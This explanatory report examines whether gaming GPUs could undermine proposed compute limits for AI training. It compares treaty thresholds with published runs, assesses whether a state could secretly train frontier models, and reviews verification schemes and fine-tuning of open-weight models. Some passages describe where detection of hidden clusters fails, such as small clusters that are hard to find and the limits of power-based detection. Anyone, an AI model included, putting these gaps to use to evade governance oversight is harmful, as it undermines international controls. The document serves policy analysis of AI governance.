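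*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

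| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of Puro-2B's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring | 10²² | 0.6 |
| Scher and colleagues: ban on further training | 10²³ | 6 |
| Scher and colleagues: ban on training | 10²⁴ | 60 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 600 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 6,000 |

The draft treaty would require monitoring for both Puro-2B and Pluralis-8B, though both are far below its threshold for a ban. Schultheis and Alistarh's run on four RTX 4090s used 1/37 of the computation at which monitoring starts.

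Monitoring would have required Luo and colleagues to submit all their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site before training Puro-2B. They could have used only techniques on an approved list, which might not have included an optimizer as new as Hyperball.

A training run can break one of these limits and still be far smaller than a frontier run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a 500th the size of Grok 4's, and by the earlier projection about 600 RTX 5090s could finish it in four months. Scher and colleagues set the ban that low partly because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and partly to allow for better training methods. Other proposals are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set thresholds, with bans starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Gaming cards are therefore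 a much more immediate problem for the strictest proposal than for existing laws.

### How the draft treaty would count gaming cards

The draft treaty would also require owners to place any group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as chips designed mainly for AI, but they include GPUs in general and add that the term may cover other hardware that people can repurpose. Their notes explain that they avoid a sharp line between AI chips and other chips, and instead consider whether the chips could train or run AI models and how much capacity they have together. The rule would cover a large cluster of gaming cards but exempt a single gaming PC.

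A group of chips can exceed the limit through its total speed or by having more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents by BF16 peak | Memory, GB | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 RTX 5090s (Puro-2B, Phase 1) | 5 | 768 | No |
| 96 RTX 5090s (Puro-2B, Phase 2) | 20 | 3,072 | Yes, by speed and memory |
| 64 RTX 4090s (MEPipe) | 11 | 1,536 | Yes, by memory |
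| 64 RTX 3090s (Merak) | 5 | 1,536 | Yes, by memory |

For gaming cards, the memory limit is usually the stricter of the two. Forty RTX 5090s have 1,280 GB of memory but only the BF16 speed of 8.5 H100s. At the per-card speed of Puro-2B's first phase, they would take 12 days to reach 10²² FLOP and more than three years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate 7 days and two years for 16 H100s, so their hardware limit restricts gaming cards more than it restricts H100s.

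The number of H100-equivalents in a cluster, when counted by speed, depends on the number format. The draft multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each input. At 16 bits, an H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 and an RTX 5090 scores 209.5 × 16 = 3,352, or 0.21 H100-equivalents. At its 4-bit peak, the RTX 5090 scores 1,676 × 4 = 6,704, or 0.42. The 96 cards then count as 41 H100s instead of 20, and the 24 cards as 10 instead of 5. The change doesn't move either cluster across the limit, but a real treaty would have to specify the format.

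The limit would also need an exception for ordinary gaming. Scher and colleagues set it so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, noting that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. But 41 RTX 5090s, which cost about $82,000 at the launch price, would exceed the memory limit. So would a gaming café with 54 RTX 4090s, because the definition includes chips that are merely in the same place. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

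The treaty also works badly for pooled cards. Its definition of a cluster includes chips networked to work on the same task, so the Pluralis-8B network, with the peak speed of 40 H100s, would count as one cluster. Each cluster must be in a declared facility, which is impossible for cards in hundreds of different places, so the treaty would in effect ban a volunteer run of that size.

The treaty could also restrict some of the research. It covers decentralized training methods that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say governments might have to add other topics to the restrictions, such as research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Papers such as those on Agora and LLMQ might then need review before publication, or be illegal.

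### The argument that a state could secretly reach the frontier

The argument for concern about gaming cards has five premises:

1. Gaming cards can train real language models.
2. People around the world own large numbers of them.
3. Their owners can pool them.
4. A pool can grow large enough to train a frontier model.
5. A state could do all this in secret.

Puro-2B settles the first of these for small models. For models of tens of billions of parameters, the evidence consists of speed tests.

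Many people own gaming cards because NVIDIA sells them to the public, but a state can use those cards only if it acquires them or persuades their owners to take part. Completed runs at a single site have used at most 96 cards. Volunteers contributed over 1,700 cards to Node0-7.5B, but only for a short run.

Puro-2B and Pluralis-8B also show that pooling GPUs works, within limits, although gaming cards did only about a tenth of the work for Pluralis-8B. Rahman models training spread across many small sites and concludes that it could undermine limits on computation. All the configurations in the results use datacentre chips, however, so the study is only indirect evidence about gaming cards.

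No direct evidence supports the step from there to the frontier. Even the most favourable estimate, four months to a year of training on 60,000 cards, depends on several untested methods all working together, and the resulting model would only match the frontier of early 2025.

Nobody has tested the premise about secrecy. Every team in this record published its work, so none had to hide its purchases, electricity use or staff. These runs therefore can't show that a secret run would fail. A defender of the argument can add that a state would not publish a paper about a hidden cluster and would have more money than any of these teams. The published runs are a minimum for what is possible.

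That reply is fair, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. A secret cluster would face the same slow links and limit on useful batch size. It would also face difficulties that the open runs avoided, since Luo and colleagues could publish their problems and use other people's software freely, and Pluralis could recruit strangers.

Both ways of getting enough cards would also be hard to keep secret. Pooling cards that people already own would take thousands of participants, any of whom might talk. Gathering the cards in one place would take a lot of electricity. Sixty thousand RTX 5090s would draw about 35 MW, while H100s with the same peak speed would draw about 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if they use datacentre chips. Gaming cards would reach 10 MW with much less computing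 power.

Detection at that size is likely but not certain. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sixty thousand RTX 5090s equal about 12,700 H100s, near the bottom of that range, but they use more power than that many H100s, which should make them easier to find.

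The 600 cards needed for 10²⁴ FLOP equal about 127 H100s, eight times the draft treaty's hardware limit, but they would draw only about 0.35 MW. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of around 100 H100-equivalents are hard to find, and they rely mainly on sales records, monitoring of illegal trade, inspections and informants to detect them. Secretly violating the strictest proposed ban is therefore much more plausible than secretly training a frontier model.

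### How verification researchers treat consumer hardware

Researchers who design verification systems have mostly left gaming cards out of scope. Shavit (2023) deliberately excluded them in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, giving the RTX 4090 as an example. Shavit's reasons were that large training runs needed datacentre chips to avoid a large loss of efficiency, and that policing people's use of their own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

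The system that Shavit proposes would make each datacentre chip occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run produced each record. If q is the chance that a sampled chip holds evidence of a forbidden run, inspectors who want to catch the run with probability p must check

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

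chips. If a tenth of the owner's chips hold such evidence, 29 checks are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding it, however many chips there are in total. But sampling only works on chips that inspectors know about and that keep these records. Shavit accepts that older chips and less efficient consumer hardware set a minimum size for the runs that the system can detect.

In an appendix, Shavit suggests two options if large-scale training on consumer cards becomes practical. One is to look for the data centres themselves, as nuclear inspectors look for undeclared facilities, and the other is to regulate the high-capacity switches that connect servers. Later work gives some support to the second idea, since Puro-2B, Merak and MEPipe all used InfiniBand networks of 100 Gbps or more. However, Pluralis-8B was trained without such a network, at 22 percent utilization.

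Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect inspectors to classify some chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls already do. They warn that distributed training makes it harder to exclude small sites. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. NVIDIA's gaming chips come from the same few factories, so governments could count them there. Tracking each card afterwards would be much harder, because so many go to private buyers.

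Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

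The first three layers need access to the chips, so they are of little use against a pool of gaming cards that inspectors don't know about. The last three depend on people. Baker and colleagues say these three layers could help with every part of verification, including the search for large, decentralized collections of AI chips. Secrecy would be hardest for a very large project. A cluster of 60,000 gaming cards might have a failure every 12 to 51 minutes, so it would need a large repair crew as well as engineers, and any of them could report it. A 600-card cluster might need only a small team. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the three layers would be. The effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

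Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verification problem into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer GPUs to later research. However, they warn that consumer GPUs will become more relevant as hardware improves and training methods need less bandwidth.

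Better training methods could matter more than better cards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued and applied equally to small runs, a run of Puro-2B's size could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models in less than four years. Puro-2B's cheaper version matched a model from two years earlier with a sixth of the computation, which fits a slightly slower trend. Some of that gain came from text written by larger models, which had to be trained first.

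This trend is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware. Without limits on research, they argue, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Fine-tuning open-weight models

Fine-tuning existing models is a more immediate concern than secret pretraining, because it already works on one or two GPUs. Companies publish the weights of many capable models, and anyone can download them.

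Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. The small models trailed by 6 to 12 months:

| Measure | Average lag, months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, ratings by users | 12.4 |

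For example, LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024, when it was among the best models. By July 2025, Grok 4 had the best score, at 87 percent.

The real lags are probably longer than these. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be larger. The longest lag in the table comes from user ratings, which fits that explanation.

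Epoch AI bases the size limit on the memory of an RTX 5090, which has 29.8 GiB usable. It sets aside 6.6 GiB for the data the model stores about the text so far and 2 GiB for other software. The remaining 21.2 GiB, or 22.8 billion bytes, must hold the weights. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit storage, that is enough for about 42 billion parameters, and Epoch AI uses a limit of 40 billion. Reasoning models that write about 20,000 tokens per answer need 15 GiB for the stored data, instead of 6.6, which would lower the limit to about 25 billion.

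This calculation is for running a model. Fine-tuning needs more memory, but Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 33B model on a single 24 GB card, and Answer.AI's software can fine-tune a 70B model on two. Many of the models in Epoch AI's comparison are therefore small enough to fine-tune at home.

No proposed limit on computation would catch fine-tuning on a pair of gaming GPUs. Fine-tuning a 70B model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/3,600 of the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. At the speed of Answer.AI's test, two RTX 4090s would need 24 years to reach 10²³ FLOP, where the treaty bans further training. Scher and colleagues chose that limit to prevent large changes to existing models, but they concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models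 with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public.

Shavit similarly concluded two years earlier that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs, and that some fine-tuned models could do serious harm. Shavit therefore proposes regulating the original training run, before there are weights to copy.

A small group with gaming cards can adapt a strong open model to a harmful purpose, but in the published tests fine-tuning mostly changed how a model behaved and added little general knowledge. The group's abilities therefore depend mainly on which models developers release. A ban on large new training runs would eventually end the supply of stronger models, while registering gaming cards would do almost nothing about the models already available.
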